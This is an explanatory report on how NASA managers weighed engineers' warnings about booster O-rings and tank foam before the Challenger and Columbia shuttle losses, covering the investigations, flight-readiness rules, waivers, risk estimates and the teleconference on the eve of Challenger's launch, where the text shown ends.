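# How NASA Managers Handled Engineers' Warnings Before the Challenger and Columbia Accidents

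## How did NASA decide that a shuttle was safe to fly?

The Space Shuttle was a partly reusable spacecraft that NASA, the US civil space agency, flew from 1981 to 2011. NASA lost two shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and all fourteen people aboard died. Before each accident, engineers had worried about the part that failed. In a teleconference the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers who worked on its boosters advised against launching in the cold, but their managers reversed the advice. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of its wing, but managers cancelled the requests.

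Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, on the shuttle program's 25th mission, designated 51-L. All seven crew members died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, traced the loss to the joint between the two lower segments of the right booster, where rubber seals failed to hold back gas from the burning propellant. Cameras recorded smoke near the joint less than a second after ignition and a flame at about 58 seconds. The escaping gas burned into the external fuel tank, the tank broke apart, and aerodynamic forces destroyed the shuttle.

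Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003 on STS-107, a sixteen-day research mission. During the climb, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external tank, hit the front edge of the left wing and breached it. The damage did no harm in orbit, but when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing. The shuttle broke up at about 9 a.m. Eastern time, at 207,000 feet and more than 12,500 miles an hour, according to SpaceRef's *Hearing Charter*, a briefing for members of Congress. All seven astronauts died.

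### The two investigations

President Ronald Reagan created the Rogers Commission six days after the Challenger accident. His *Executive Order 12546* (1986) allowed up to twenty members, and thirteen served. William Rogers, a lawyer who had been Attorney General and then Secretary of State, chaired it, and Neil Armstrong, who had commanded Apollo 11, was vice chairman. The physicist Richard Feynman and the astronaut Sally Ride were also members. They had 120 days to establish the probable cause of the accident and recommend what NASA should do in response. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Names 12 for Shuttle Probe*, the Commission had full access to NASA's data but started without the power to subpoena witnesses, which the White House said Reagan would grant if the members needed it. Rogers told reporters that the inquiry was "not adversarial as far as NASA is concerned". After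 the members learned of the teleconference, and that senior NASA managers had not known about it, they turned to how the agency made its launch decisions. They reported on 6 June 1986.

NASA itself began the investigation of Columbia when its Administrator, Sean O'Keefe, activated the Columbia Accident Investigation Board under a standing charter. The charter, reproduced in SpaceRef's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) Charter* (2003), called for at least seven members. Harold Gehman, a retired Navy admiral, chaired the board. According to Troxell's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Synopsis*, the members included the heads of the Navy's and the Air Force's safety centers and the chief of aviation safety at a Department of Transportation research center. Sally Ride joined this board too.

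Democrats in Congress doubted that a panel appointed by the head of NASA, Sean O'Keefe, could judge the agency. Voice of America reported that the Board was replacing its original NASA staff with people from outside the agency. O'Keefe also amended the Board's charter to remove any requirement, "either real or perceived", that its chairman, Harold Gehman, coordinate with NASA or wait for its approval, according to the announcement carried by SpaceNews. The Board's 13 members and about 120 investigators worked for nearly seven months, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Synopsis*. Their report, published in August 2003, covered NASA's budgets, history and organization as well as the foam, because they suspected early on that the accident was not a random event.

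Both bodies worked with hindsight. Much of the Challenger record is testimony from people who already knew how the flight had ended, and the witnesses contradict one another on some points, such as what Thiokol was recommending on the afternoon before the launch.

### The parts that failed

On the launch pad, the winged orbiter that carried the crew was attached to the side of the external tank, which held liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen for the orbiter's engines. A solid rocket booster stood on each side of the tank. The boosters burned for about two minutes and then dropped away.

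Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters' motors, delivered each motor in four segments, which crews at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida stacked. Engineers called the joints between these segments field joints. In each joint, a steel tongue (the tang) around the bottom rim of the upper segment slid into a U-shaped channel (the clevis) around the top rim of the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, lay in grooves between the metal surfaces. Heat-resistant putty lined the joint on the side facing the propellant.

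The O-rings had to move to seal the joint. The designers intended the pressure at ignition to push the putty outward, compressing the air in front of it and forcing the primary O-ring into the gap between tang and clevis. This had to happen in a fraction of a second, because the same pressure bent the joint and widened the gap. The Rogers Commission put the widening at the primary O-ring of the lowest field joint at about 0.029 inches. If the ring moved too late, hot gas blew past it. The secondary O-ring was a backup, but it too could lose contact with the metal as the joint bent. Cold made both rings slower to seal, because cold rubber takes longer to spring back into shape.

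The foam on the external tank insulated the propellants, which were kept at minus 297 and minus 423 degrees Fahrenheit. Without it, they would have boiled, and ice would have built up on the outside of the tank and broken off at launch. Machines sprayed an inch or two of foam over most of the tank. Technicians applied a thicker layer around certain fittings and shaped it by hand. They made the two bipod ramps, wedges of foam at the forward attachment between the tank and the orbiter, this way. The piece of foam that hit Columbia came from the left ramp.

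The foam hit part of the orbiter's protection against the heat of re-entry. Tiles covered the underside, and 44 panels of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) formed the front edges of the two wings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted in *Report Volume I* (2003) that pressing lightly with a thumbnail leaves a mark on some parts of this system. The original specification required tiles and panels to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a one-ounce weight dropped an inch. The designers assumed that only tiny pieces of debris would strike the orbiter, and a separate requirement barred the tank from shedding any debris from its critical zone. The heat shield therefore depended on the tank not shedding foam.

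### The chain of approval

In 1986 NASA ran the shuttle through four tiers of management, numbered from the top.

| Level | Who | In January 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Associate Administrator for Space Flight, NASA headquarters | Jesse Moore |
| II | Shuttle program manager, Johnson Space Center, Houston | Arnold Aldrich |
| III | Project managers for the parts of the shuttle, at several NASA centers | Lawrence Mulloy, for the boosters |
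| IV | Contractors | Joseph Kilminster of Thiokol, for the booster motors |

Mulloy worked at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, which managed the boosters and the external tank. He reported to Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle projects. William Lucas directed the center.

The Flight Readiness Review, the process for approving a flight, started with the contractors and moved up through NASA's management levels. The Rogers Commission described the steps for 51-L. Moore opened the process on 13 December 1985 with a message that set the date of the final review, and instructions went down through the levels in the first days of January. Each contractor then certified in writing that its hardware was ready to fly, with Kilminster signing for Thiokol on 9 January. The certificates went to the Level III project managers, who held their own reviews, and Marshall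 added a presentation to Lucas. Next, each project assured Aldrich at Level II that it had finished manufacture, assembly, testing and checkout. It also passed on the contractor's certification that design and performance were up to standard.

The Level I review was held about two weeks before launch. Moore chaired it, and NASA's chief engineer, Aldrich, the directors of the centers, the project managers and senior people from the contractors attended. The review for 51-L was on 15 January, and on 23 January Moore declared the mission ready to fly, provided that the teams finished the remaining work.

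A Mission Management Team took over responsibility 48 hours before launch and kept it until the crew had left the shuttle after landing. The team held a formal meeting, called L-1, one day before the scheduled launch to close the last action items, discuss new or continuing anomalies, and hear the weather forecast for the launch site and for emergency landing sites abroad. At the L-1 meeting for 51-L, on 25 January, nobody raised a technical problem. The launch then slipped to the 28th. The team met again on the afternoon of the 27th, with freezing temperatures forecast overnight, and asked all its members to call if a problem arose.

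The launch director also used a document called the Launch Commit Criteria, which set limits that conditions had to meet before liftoff. It set no limit for the surface temperature of the boosters.

The top reviewers could consider only what the lower levels gave them. For mission 51-L, the documents from the whole chain of reviews made a stack several inches thick, but the Commission found no mention of the O-ring problems in them.

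By 2003 the process had more steps but the same design. The final Flight Readiness Review for Columbia was on 9 January, a week before launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, senior managers signed a Certificate of Flight Readiness, accepting whatever identifiable risk was left. They made one exception, for a cracked part that still needed testing, and the Mission Management Team took that up again on 14 and 15 January. After liftoff a manager at Johnson chaired the team and reported to the shuttle program manager. Engineers who analysed a problem during the flight had to take their work first to the Mission Evaluation Room, the engineering office that followed each mission. Its manager then presented the work to the Mission Management Team.

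### How NASA classified faults and risks

NASA graded the shuttle's components by the worst effect their failure could have. A component was Criticality 1 if its failure could cause the loss of the crew or the vehicle, Criticality 2 if it could cause the loss of the mission, and Criticality 3 otherwise. An R meant that the component had a backup, so a 1R item threatened the crew or the vehicle only if its backup failed too. According to the Rogers Commission, analysts had to assume the most adverse conditions when they assigned these grades. Marshall listed the booster field joint as 1R in 1980 and changed it to Criticality 1 in December 1982, once its managers accepted that the secondary O-ring might not seal after the joint had bent.

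A 1977 program rule required the shuttle's subsystems to be "fail-safe", meaning that the mission could still end successfully after a failure in one of them. A component that did not meet this requirement needed a waiver, which was formal permission to fly anyway. The rule exempted the primary structure, the pressure vessels and the thermal protection system, so it did not require a backup for the panels on Columbia's wings.

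Managers could also waive other requirements, sometimes at short notice. Soon after midnight on the day of Columbia's launch, the Mission Management Team considered a new problem with the ring that attached the boosters to the tank. Material in the ring had tested below its minimum strength, so in the worst case the ring might not bear the required 1.4 times the maximum expected load. Managers waived the requirement based on an analysis of the loads expected on that flight, and the countdown continued. The ring played no part in the accident.

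A launch constraint was a recorded problem serious enough to justify not launching. In a 1980 letter quoted by the Rogers Commission, Marshall defined a constraint as any open problem coded Criticality 1, 1R, 2 or 2R, until engineers had resolved it or had "sufficient rationale" to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy described a less strict practice in his testimony. He said a constraint meant that his project had to present the latest data at the Flight Readiness Review and show that they were within past experience and that the earlier reasons for flying still held.

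Mulloy could also waive a launch constraint himself, whereas a waiver of the fail-safe rule went to headquarters. But NASA's rules required project offices to tell Level II about any constraint.

NASA used the term In-Flight Anomaly for faults that appeared during a mission. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, once the program had recorded one, a specific NASA organization had to resolve it before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or the crew. The 1986 system was broadly similar, requiring projects to log each flight anomaly and submit it through Level II to be closed. These requirements applied only after someone had classified the event as an anomaly.

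In 2003 the program also classed problems as "in family" or "out of family". A problem was in family if the program had already experienced, analysed and understood it, and out of family if it was new or fell outside the expected range. Performance outside the design limits could also count as in family if it had happened before and the program or the design project had specifically approved it.

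The shuttle could fly with a problem labeled either "accepted risk" or "no safety-of-flight issue", two terms that are easy to confuse. "Accepted risk" meant that managers acknowledged a threat that they understood, could not completely eliminate and thought unlikely to recur. "No safety-of-flight issue" meant that they understood the problem and that it posed no threat to crew or vehicle. Under both definitions somebody had to understand the hazard, so on a plain reading neither label fits a fault whose cause engineers were still looking for.

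Together, these rules meant that by default a shuttle did not fly until the people responsible had shown that it was ready. Two Thiokol witnesses told the Rogers Commission that the process had also worked this way in practice. Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, recalled that with Marshall the company had "always been in the position of defending our position". Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who specialised in the seals, said that having to prove a launch unsafe was the exact opposite of a normal readiness review. Both men were explaining how the evening before Challenger's launch had been different, so they had a reason to draw the contrast sharply, but the written procedures support their account.

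The default was weaker than it looks, though, because a team could clear a problem without fixing it, by offering a rationale for flying with it. Under Marshall's 1980 letter, the rationale only had to be "sufficient", and the managers at each review decided what that meant.

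## What was known about the O-rings before January 1986, and why did flights continue?

By the autumn of 1977, more than three years before the first shuttle flight, engineers at Marshall knew that the booster joint did not work as Thiokol intended. Thiokol had based the design on the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built. In the Titan's joints, close-fitting insulation kept most of the hot gas away from a single O-ring. Thiokol relied on putty instead, so the primary O-ring had to hold back the motor's full pressure. To fit a second ring, the designers lengthened the tang, which made the joint easier to bend.

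### The joint opened under pressure

In September 1977, Thiokol tested a motor case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Its engineers expected the pressure to push the tang and the clevis together, but according to the Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History*, the two parts bent apart by as much as 0.052 inches at the primary O-ring. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of Marshall, adds that both rings leaked. Thiokol's engineers blamed the repeated cycling rather than the design, because they had put the same rings through 20 cycles of pressure and release and the leaks came only in the last few.

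Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, disagreed. He wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and recommended a new tang. He drafted two memos that his branch chief, John Miller, signed in January 1978 and January 1979. In the first, they warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure", and in the second, they pointed out that the secondary O-ring could completely lose contact with the metal. The Commission found no reply to either memo. In February 1979 Ray took the test data to two O-ring manufacturers, and staff at one of them suggested a different type of seal.

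Ray later told investigators that he felt free to phone anyone at Marshall, so managers seem to have heard the objections and overruled them. Their main reason was that the motors worked. By 1980 Thiokol had fired seven full-size motors on the ground without a leak at the joints. But before those firings, engineers had crawled inside the assembled motors and packed extra putty into the gaps, so the firings tested the O-rings less than managers thought. In 1980 a NASA review committee asked for more full-scale tests, including firings with the propellant at 40 to 90°F. NASA answered that the existing and planned tests, together with larger O-rings and thicker shims (metal clips that tightened the joint), were enough.

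In 1980, analysts listed the joint as Criticality 1R, meaning that it had a backup, but wrote in the same entry that they could not verify that backup, the secondary O-ring, once the motor had passed about 40 percent of its maximum pressure. The change to Criticality 1 in December 1982 removed this contradiction, but the joint now needed a waiver of the fail-safe rule. Michael Weeks, a Level I official, signed the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two program managers told the Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied this.

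The managers who approved the change still thought the joint had a backup. Glynn Lunney, who ran Level II at the time, assumed that both rings would seal unless the parts combined the worst dimensions the tolerances allowed. Mulloy took the same view. The official listing did not mention this exception, and some Thiokol and Marshall documents kept describing the joint as 1R for years.

### Erosion became acceptable

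The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with 0.053 inches burned out of a primary O-ring in a field joint. Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the rings. The table draws on the Rogers Commission's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems* and shows some of the damage that followed. It includes the joints between the motor case and the nozzle, which also had two O-rings but a more dependable backup.

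| Flight | Damage | What Level I reviewers heard before a later flight |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Field joint: 0.053 inches of erosion | Nothing |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Field joint: 0.040 inches; nozzle: 0.039 | Erosion was "acceptable" |
| 41-D, August 1984 | Field joint: 0.028 inches; nozzle: 0.046, with a little soot past the primary ring | Erosion was "allowable" |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Two field joints: 0.010 and 0.038 inches, with soot past both primary rings | "Acceptable risk" |
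| 51-B, April 1985 | Nozzle: 0.171 inches on the primary ring, 0.032 on the secondary | The problem was "closed" |
| 61-A, October 1985 | Two field joints: soot past the primary rings; nozzle: 0.075 inches | Nozzle erosion was within accepted experience |
| 61-B, November 1985 | Both nozzles: 0.039 and 0.017 inches | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |

Thiokol traced the erosion to small holes in the putty, through which a jet of hot gas could strike one spot on the ring. It calculated that such a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed at about three times the motor's pressure. Mulloy presented these two figures to Level I in March 1984, after flight 41-B, and recommended flying with some erosion. The margin was about 5 percent. Thiokol later found that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. Mulloy compared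 that figure with the worst erosion seen in a field joint, 0.053 inches, and told the Commission the margin was a factor of two and a half.

A leak check done before launch was making O-ring damage more common. After stacking the segments, technicians pumped air between the two O-rings to see whether they held it. At low pressure, the putty could hold the air even if a ring was faulty, so Thiokol raised the pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure left more holes in the putty. Only one of the first nine flights, before the field joints were tested at 200 pounds, had a damaged field joint, compared with more than half of the flights afterwards. For the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 percent at 50 pounds to 56 percent at 100 and 88 percent at 200. Thiokol and NASA knew this but kept the higher pressure because they wanted proof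 before launch that each primary ring could seal.

NASA's deputy administrator, Hans Mark, ordered a formal review of the joints in April 1984. The work was due at the end of May, but Thiokol did not give its final answer until August 1985.

### Flight 51-C and the cold

When 51-C launched on 24 January 1985, its O-rings were at about 53°F, the coldest of any flight until then. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol seal specialist, inspected the recovered boosters. He found soot past the primary rings of two field joints, in one case over almost a third of the circumference, with signs of heat on the secondary ring. He told the Commission that this was more serious than the usual damage, in which a jet of gas struck a ring that had already sealed. On 51-C, gas had flowed around a ring before it sealed, which removed rubber much faster. The joint would then hold only if the ring sealed before it lost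 too much rubber.

Boisjoly blamed the cold, and in February Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had "enhanced probability of blow-by", but described the condition as "not desirable" but "acceptable". In *Pre-Disaster Background*, his later account of that year, Boisjoly wrote that NASA's program managers insisted on softer wording for the higher reviews. The surviving charts partly support this. An 18-page briefing for a review at Marshall mentioned temperature, but Mulloy took only one or two charts to Level I, and they did not mention it.

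In March, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson had the rubber tested. Testers squeezed an O-ring between two metal plates, then drew the plates apart about as fast as the joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. It lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F it had still not recovered when the testers stopped after ten minutes. In flight, the erosion and blow-by happened within about 0.6 seconds of ignition. The test left out the gas pressure that helped seal a real joint, so it did not directly predict what would happen in flight, but it showed that temperature strongly affected how the rubber recovered. According to Boisjoly, Thiokol's engineering managers thought the results too sensitive to release, and NASA did not see them until July.

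### Flight 51-B and the six waivers

Flight 51-B launched on 29 April 1985. Thiokol did not open one of the flight's nozzle joints until 25 June, after another shuttle had flown. The primary O-ring had eroded by 0.171 inches and had never sealed. The secondary ring had also eroded, but it held. Mulloy explained to the Commission that the calculated maximum erosion of 0.090 inches applied only if the primary ring sealed. It therefore did not cover the more dangerous case, in which the ring failed to seal.

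In July 1985 Mulloy and a Marshall committee responded with a launch constraint, which Mulloy then waived for each of the next six flights, from 51-F that month to 61-C in January 1986. He reasoned that Thiokol had leak-checked the failed nozzle joint at only 100 pounds per square inch, so the putty had probably hidden a ring that could never have sealed. He thought a check at 200 pounds would prevent a repeat, and the field joints were already checked at that pressure. Sally Ride objected at the hearings that if the analysis of the nozzle joint had turned out wrong, NASA should have doubted the similar analysis of the field joint too.

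The Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* found that Moore at Level I and Aldrich at Level II did not know of the constraint or the waivers, so Marshall had not followed the rule on reporting constraints. Mulloy did describe the 51-B erosion at a Level I review on 2 July, but he presented the problem as solved.

The constraint still applied to Challenger's last flight, and Mulloy testified that he had waived it again. Nobody raised it in the reviews for that flight, an omission Mulloy blamed on a clerical error. In December 1985 Marshall had asked Thiokol to help close old problem reports, and Thiokol's Brian Russell wrote a letter proposing to close the O-ring problems, although his team was still working on a fix. Asked why, he told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said that he had rejected the proposal, but that the staff who ran the tracking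 system marked the problem as closed anyway. The dates fit this explanation poorly, because the staff logged Thiokol's request on 18 December but did not mark the problem as closed until 23 January, eight days after the Level I review. The error also could not explain the same omission before earlier flights, since the Commission found no mention of the constraint in the briefing documents for any readiness review.

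### The warnings of 1985

On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. He warned that if a field joint failed the way the 51-B nozzle joint had, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and the result could be "loss of human life". He asked for a full-time team with the authority to fix the seals, but did not ask for flights to stop. Lund announced a task force on 20 August. Boisjoly recalled that his boss had stamped the memo "company private" and that few people saw it before he read it to the Commission.

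NASA headquarters also received warnings. One of its engineers saw the damaged 51-B rings in Utah, and Weeks received a memo about them within three days. On 23 July Richard Cook, a budget analyst in the shuttle program, wrote to his superior that the seals were compromising flight safety, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

At Level I's request, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on 19 August. They listed all the damage so far and called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical". They asked for faster work on a fix, but said it was safe to keep flying if the joints were clean, passed the 200-pound leak check and squeezed the O-rings enough. They proposed no minimum temperature for launch. Feynman (1987) said in a lecture that he noticed the contradiction between the two recommendations as soon as he saw the page. After the briefing,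 Mulloy asked to close the 1984 order for a review, and the next shuttle flew on 27 August. The Commission concluded that headquarters had heard enough to require a fix before that flight. That conclusion makes Level I partly responsible, even though nobody had told its managers about the launch constraint.

On 22 August, Thompson proposed thicker shims and a slightly larger O-ring as a quick remedy, in a memo reproduced in the Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials*. He estimated that in one example the two changes would nearly double the squeeze on the rings. Thiokol did not adopt the larger ring. Thompson told the Commission that it would have been too tight in the joints Thiokol assembled at its factory, and that some people worried about confusing two nearly identical sizes if only the field joints used it.

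The task force soon ran into trouble. On 1 October Robert Ebeling, who managed the assembly of the motors at Thiokol, opened a report to the company's booster motor project director, Allan McDonald, with the word "HELP!" He complained that only eight to ten engineers were committed to the work, that other departments resisted it and that the team produced more paperwork than data. He wanted people to act on spoken requests. Two days later, Boisjoly and his colleagues met Kilminster and asked for specialists in manufacturing, quality and safety, and for four to six technicians. Kilminster refused and told them to push each task through the company themselves. By December the team had run one hot-gas test, and early results suggested that the test chamber needed a redesign. Ebeling told fellow members that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the joint, but he later told the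 Commission that he had voiced this "not to the right people".

Thiokol also sought outside help. In October Boisjoly presented the joint to about 130 engineers at a conference, but no one offered a solution. Marshall's instructions were to talk about improving the joint and not to stress the urgency.

None of the written warnings from these months asked NASA to ground the shuttle. Boisjoly and Thompson wanted people, tests and parts while flights continued. The engineers did not challenge the assumption that the joint was safe enough to use until a better one was ready. Some of the permanent fixes would have taken years.

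### Why managers thought it was safe

Mulloy and his colleagues gave three reasons for flying: the calculated limit on erosion, the secondary O-ring and the record of successful flights. Each reason depended on the others. When the primary ring let gas past on 51-C, Thiokol pointed to the secondary ring, which officially no longer counted as a backup. When damage recurred, managers compared it with earlier damage that had done no harm and called it "within experience base". The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this gradual acceptance of damage the normalization of deviance.

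*The Challenger Accident* argues that the managers acted in good faith and could not have predicted the accident, because they had studied the joint, had far more good test results than bad ones and believed it was safe. The record supports the claim that they believed the joint was safe, but it offers less support for their reasons, since they had not tested the joint as it was flown and knew by June 1985 that a primary ring had failed.

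In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman attacked the idea of a safety margin on erosion. Officials had noted that the erosion on 51-C reached a third of the ring's radius. They reasoned that because a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, this left "a safety factor of three". But the O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, and Feynman compared the erosion to a bridge beam cracking a third of the way through under its normal load. Engineers add a safety factor so that a beam will not crack under unexpected loads. If it cracks under the expected load, the design has failed, even if the bridge still stands.

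He also examined the erosion model. It assumed that the depth of erosion varied with the heat on the rubber raised to the power 0.58, an exponent fitted to data on a similar material. Some data points were twice the fitted value and others half, so erosion could easily be double the prediction. If the 0.090-inch maximum was equally uncertain, the uncertainty was far larger than the original 5 percent margin. No formula could give the strength of the jet, because that depended on the holes in the putty.

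Feynman likened the argument from past success to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little reason to expect to survive the next. The O-ring damage varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody understood, and he saw no reason to think the worst had already happened. He found that NASA had similarly relaxed its standards for the shuttle's main engines. It had at first required two sample engines to run for twice the time it wanted to certify. Later it allowed certain turbine blades to run for as long as the blades in which it had first found cracks.

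Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, and management put it at about 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Of nearly 2,900 earlier solid rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that care might bring the failure rate for a mature rocket a little below 1 in 100, but each shuttle used two rockets, which roughly doubled the risk.

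Engineers also disagreed among themselves about the risk. For the main engines alone, Marshall's engineers estimated a failure rate of 1 in 300 and an independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100, but engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated 1 in 10,000. Even so, the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 per flight is very hard to reconcile with what happened. If it had been correct, the chance of losing a shuttle within the first 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000. With a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, that chance would have been more than 1 in 5.

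### The pressure to fly more often

NASA had promised cheap, routine access to space, which depended on flying often. It originally planned up to 60 launches a year, according to the GAO, Congress's auditing agency. In 1985 its goal was 24 a year by 1990. NASA flew nine times in 1985 and scheduled 15 flights for 1986.

The Rogers Commission's *Pressures on the System* concluded that nine flights had already strained the program and that it would probably not have managed 15 flights. The two training simulators could prepare crews for 12 to 15 flights a year at most. NASA had received only 32,000 of the 50,000 spare parts it needed, so technicians took parts from one orbiter for use in another, including 45 for Challenger before its last flight. Some contract employees at Kennedy worked 72 hours a week or more. Fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen minutes before an attempted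 launch on 6 January 1986.

The Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed the agency to launch Challenger. According to a rumor, the White House wanted the crew to speak live during the President's State of the Union address, but everyone who would have arranged this denied that it was planned. The pressure to fly came from NASA's commitments to its customers and from a national policy that made the shuttle the country's main launcher. In a recommendation reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the Commission called this pressure "relentless" and told NASA to set a flight rate its resources could support.

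Most of the evidence of schedule pressure concerned training, parts and staff, and the Commission said only that schedule commitments "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". For the O-rings, the schedule most clearly affected the reviews. The Level I review for Challenger took place while the previous mission, 61-C, was still in orbit, and Mulloy reported no anomalies from that flight. Four days later, inspectors finished examining its boosters and found erosion in a field joint and damage in both nozzle joints.

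## What happened on the evening before Challenger's launch?

At 12:36 p.m. on Monday 27 January 1986, NASA called off that day's attempt to launch Challenger because of strong crosswinds. Managers hoped to try again at 9:38 the next morning, and they asked the project offices and contractors whether anything would prevent a launch then. Mulloy's staff checked whether the freezing temperatures forecast for that night would affect some batteries and fuel units on the boosters. They expected no trouble, and nobody mentioned the O-rings.

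Larry Wear, who ran the motor project at Marshall under Mulloy, was the first to ask what the cold might do to the motors. At about 1 p.m. he asked Boyd Brinton of Thiokol whether the company was worried about the forecast, and what it had said about cold after flight 51-C. Brinton phoned the plant in Utah. At about 2:30 p.m. Florida time Robert Ebeling, the manager who had written "HELP!" in October, held an hour-long meeting with the engineers. He later told the Rogers Commission that they were "very adamant", because the forecast was "way below our data base".

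Ebeling then phoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch. Ebeling had heard that the temperature might fall to 18°F. McDonald obtained the launch center's forecast, which was a low of 22°F at about 6 a.m. and 26°F at launch time. McDonald testified to the Commission that he told Ebeling to bring in Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, and to have the engineers recommend a minimum launch temperature and justify it. He wanted "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

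McDonald could not reach Mulloy, so he called Cecil Houston, Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy. Houston alerted Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy. A first conference call followed at 5:45 p.m. The connection was poor, Thiokol had not yet sent any data, and both Mulloy and McDonald missed the call. Thiokol thought NASA should wait until noon or the afternoon to launch. Lovingood understood this as advice to delay, but Reinartz told the Commission he had heard only "questions and issues" that needed study. At about 6:30 p.m. Lovingood phoned Reinartz and told him that if Thiokol persisted, NASA should not launch. By then the participants had arranged a second call, which would include more people and Thiokol's charts.

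### The engineers' case

The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m., half an hour late, because the charts were still arriving by fax. The Commission listed 34 participants at three sites.

| Site | Participants | Among them |
|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's plant in Utah | 14, all from Thiokol | Jerry Mason, Calvin Wiggins, Joseph Kilminster, Robert Lund, Roger Boisjoly, Arnold Thompson, Robert Ebeling |
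| Marshall, in Alabama | 13 from Marshall, 2 from Thiokol | George Hardy, Judson Lovingood, Larry Wear |
| Kennedy, in Florida | 3 from Marshall, 2 from Thiokol | Stanley Reinartz, Lawrence Mulloy, Cecil Houston, Allan McDonald |

Mason was the senior vice president who ran Thiokol's Utah operations. The other three vice presidents there, Wiggins, Kilminster and Lund, ranked below him. Hardy was Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, and Mulloy relied on him for engineering advice.

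Nobody recorded the call. Mulloy told the Commission on 14 February that NASA did not tape such discussions, though he had taken notes. Commission member Eugene Covert proposed collecting everyone's notes to "see if they all attended the same meeting". The accounts agree on the main events but differ on tone, on who prompted what, and on what certain remarks meant.

Boisjoly and Thompson argued that the cold would disrupt the timing of the seal. The leak check before launch had pushed the primary O-ring to the wrong side of its groove. At ignition, the gas had to move the ring 0.02 to 0.03 inches across the groove and then squeeze it into the gap between the metal parts. The secondary ring was already on the correct side. For roughly the first 170 milliseconds the joint barely opened, so if gas got past the primary ring, it would press the secondary ring into place. Between 170 and 330 milliseconds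 the joint was opening, and the engineers no longer thought the secondary ring was highly likely to seal; after 330 milliseconds they could not count on it.

Cold weather would slow the primary ring down. It would harden the rubber, and Boisjoly compared using the hardened rubber to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. It would also thicken the grease around the ring and shrink the ring slightly, so the metal would squeeze it less. Boisjoly feared that gas would still be getting past the primary ring when the joint began to open, and that the secondary ring might be unable to take over by then.

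Boisjoly's evidence was mainly the soot found after the cold launch of 51-C and laboratory tests of O-rings at different temperatures. Someone on the line objected that flight 61-A had also come back with soot past its primary rings, although its O-rings had been at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that he had inspected the hardware from both flights, and that the soot from 51-C was blacker and had spread much further. He later told the Commission that when the listeners asked him to quantify his concern, he could not, and said only that the cold was "away from goodness".

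One of Boisjoly's charts came unchanged from the August briefing at NASA headquarters, where Thiokol had used it to explain why the shuttle could keep flying. In August he had accepted that argument for normal conditions, meaning those the company had already flown in. He now thought the forecast weather would put the joint outside those conditions.

Lund's conclusions arrived by fax after the discussion had started. Mulloy told the Commission that he had been looking at data for about an hour before he knew what Thiokol was recommending. Lund advised against launching unless the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, the temperature Thiokol had calculated for 51-C. The engineers chose 53°F because it was the limit of their experience, not because they had calculated that the joint would fail at 52°F. Lund later explained that "we just don't know how much further we can go".

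### The replies from Marshall

Mulloy asked for a recommendation from Kilminster, the Thiokol manager who formally certified the motors to him. Kilminster said he could not recommend launching, given the engineers' advice. Mulloy then gave his own reading of the data. He said that gas had been reaching the O-rings since the second shuttle flight and that every level of NASA had accepted this. He also said that gas had leaked past the rings on a warm day as well as a cold one. He argued that the cold might slow the primary ring, but the secondary ring would seal before the joint opened.

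He told the Commission that Lund's recommendation had surprised him. After 51-C, Thiokol had said that the next flight might suffer the same damage but would still be safe, and nobody had proposed a minimum temperature then. This was reasonable to ask about, but Thiokol had given that assurance about a flight planned for much warmer weather, so it did not cover a launch at 26°F.

Reinartz asked Hardy for his opinion. Boisjoly and McDonald both recalled Hardy saying that he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation. Hardy testified that he had said "somewhat appalled" and was referring to how Thiokol had used some of its data. He thought the tests on cold rubber applied to what happened after the joint had opened, while the argument was about the moment before. Mason remembered the word "appalled" coming up "over and over". Lund said it had made him wonder what he had missed.

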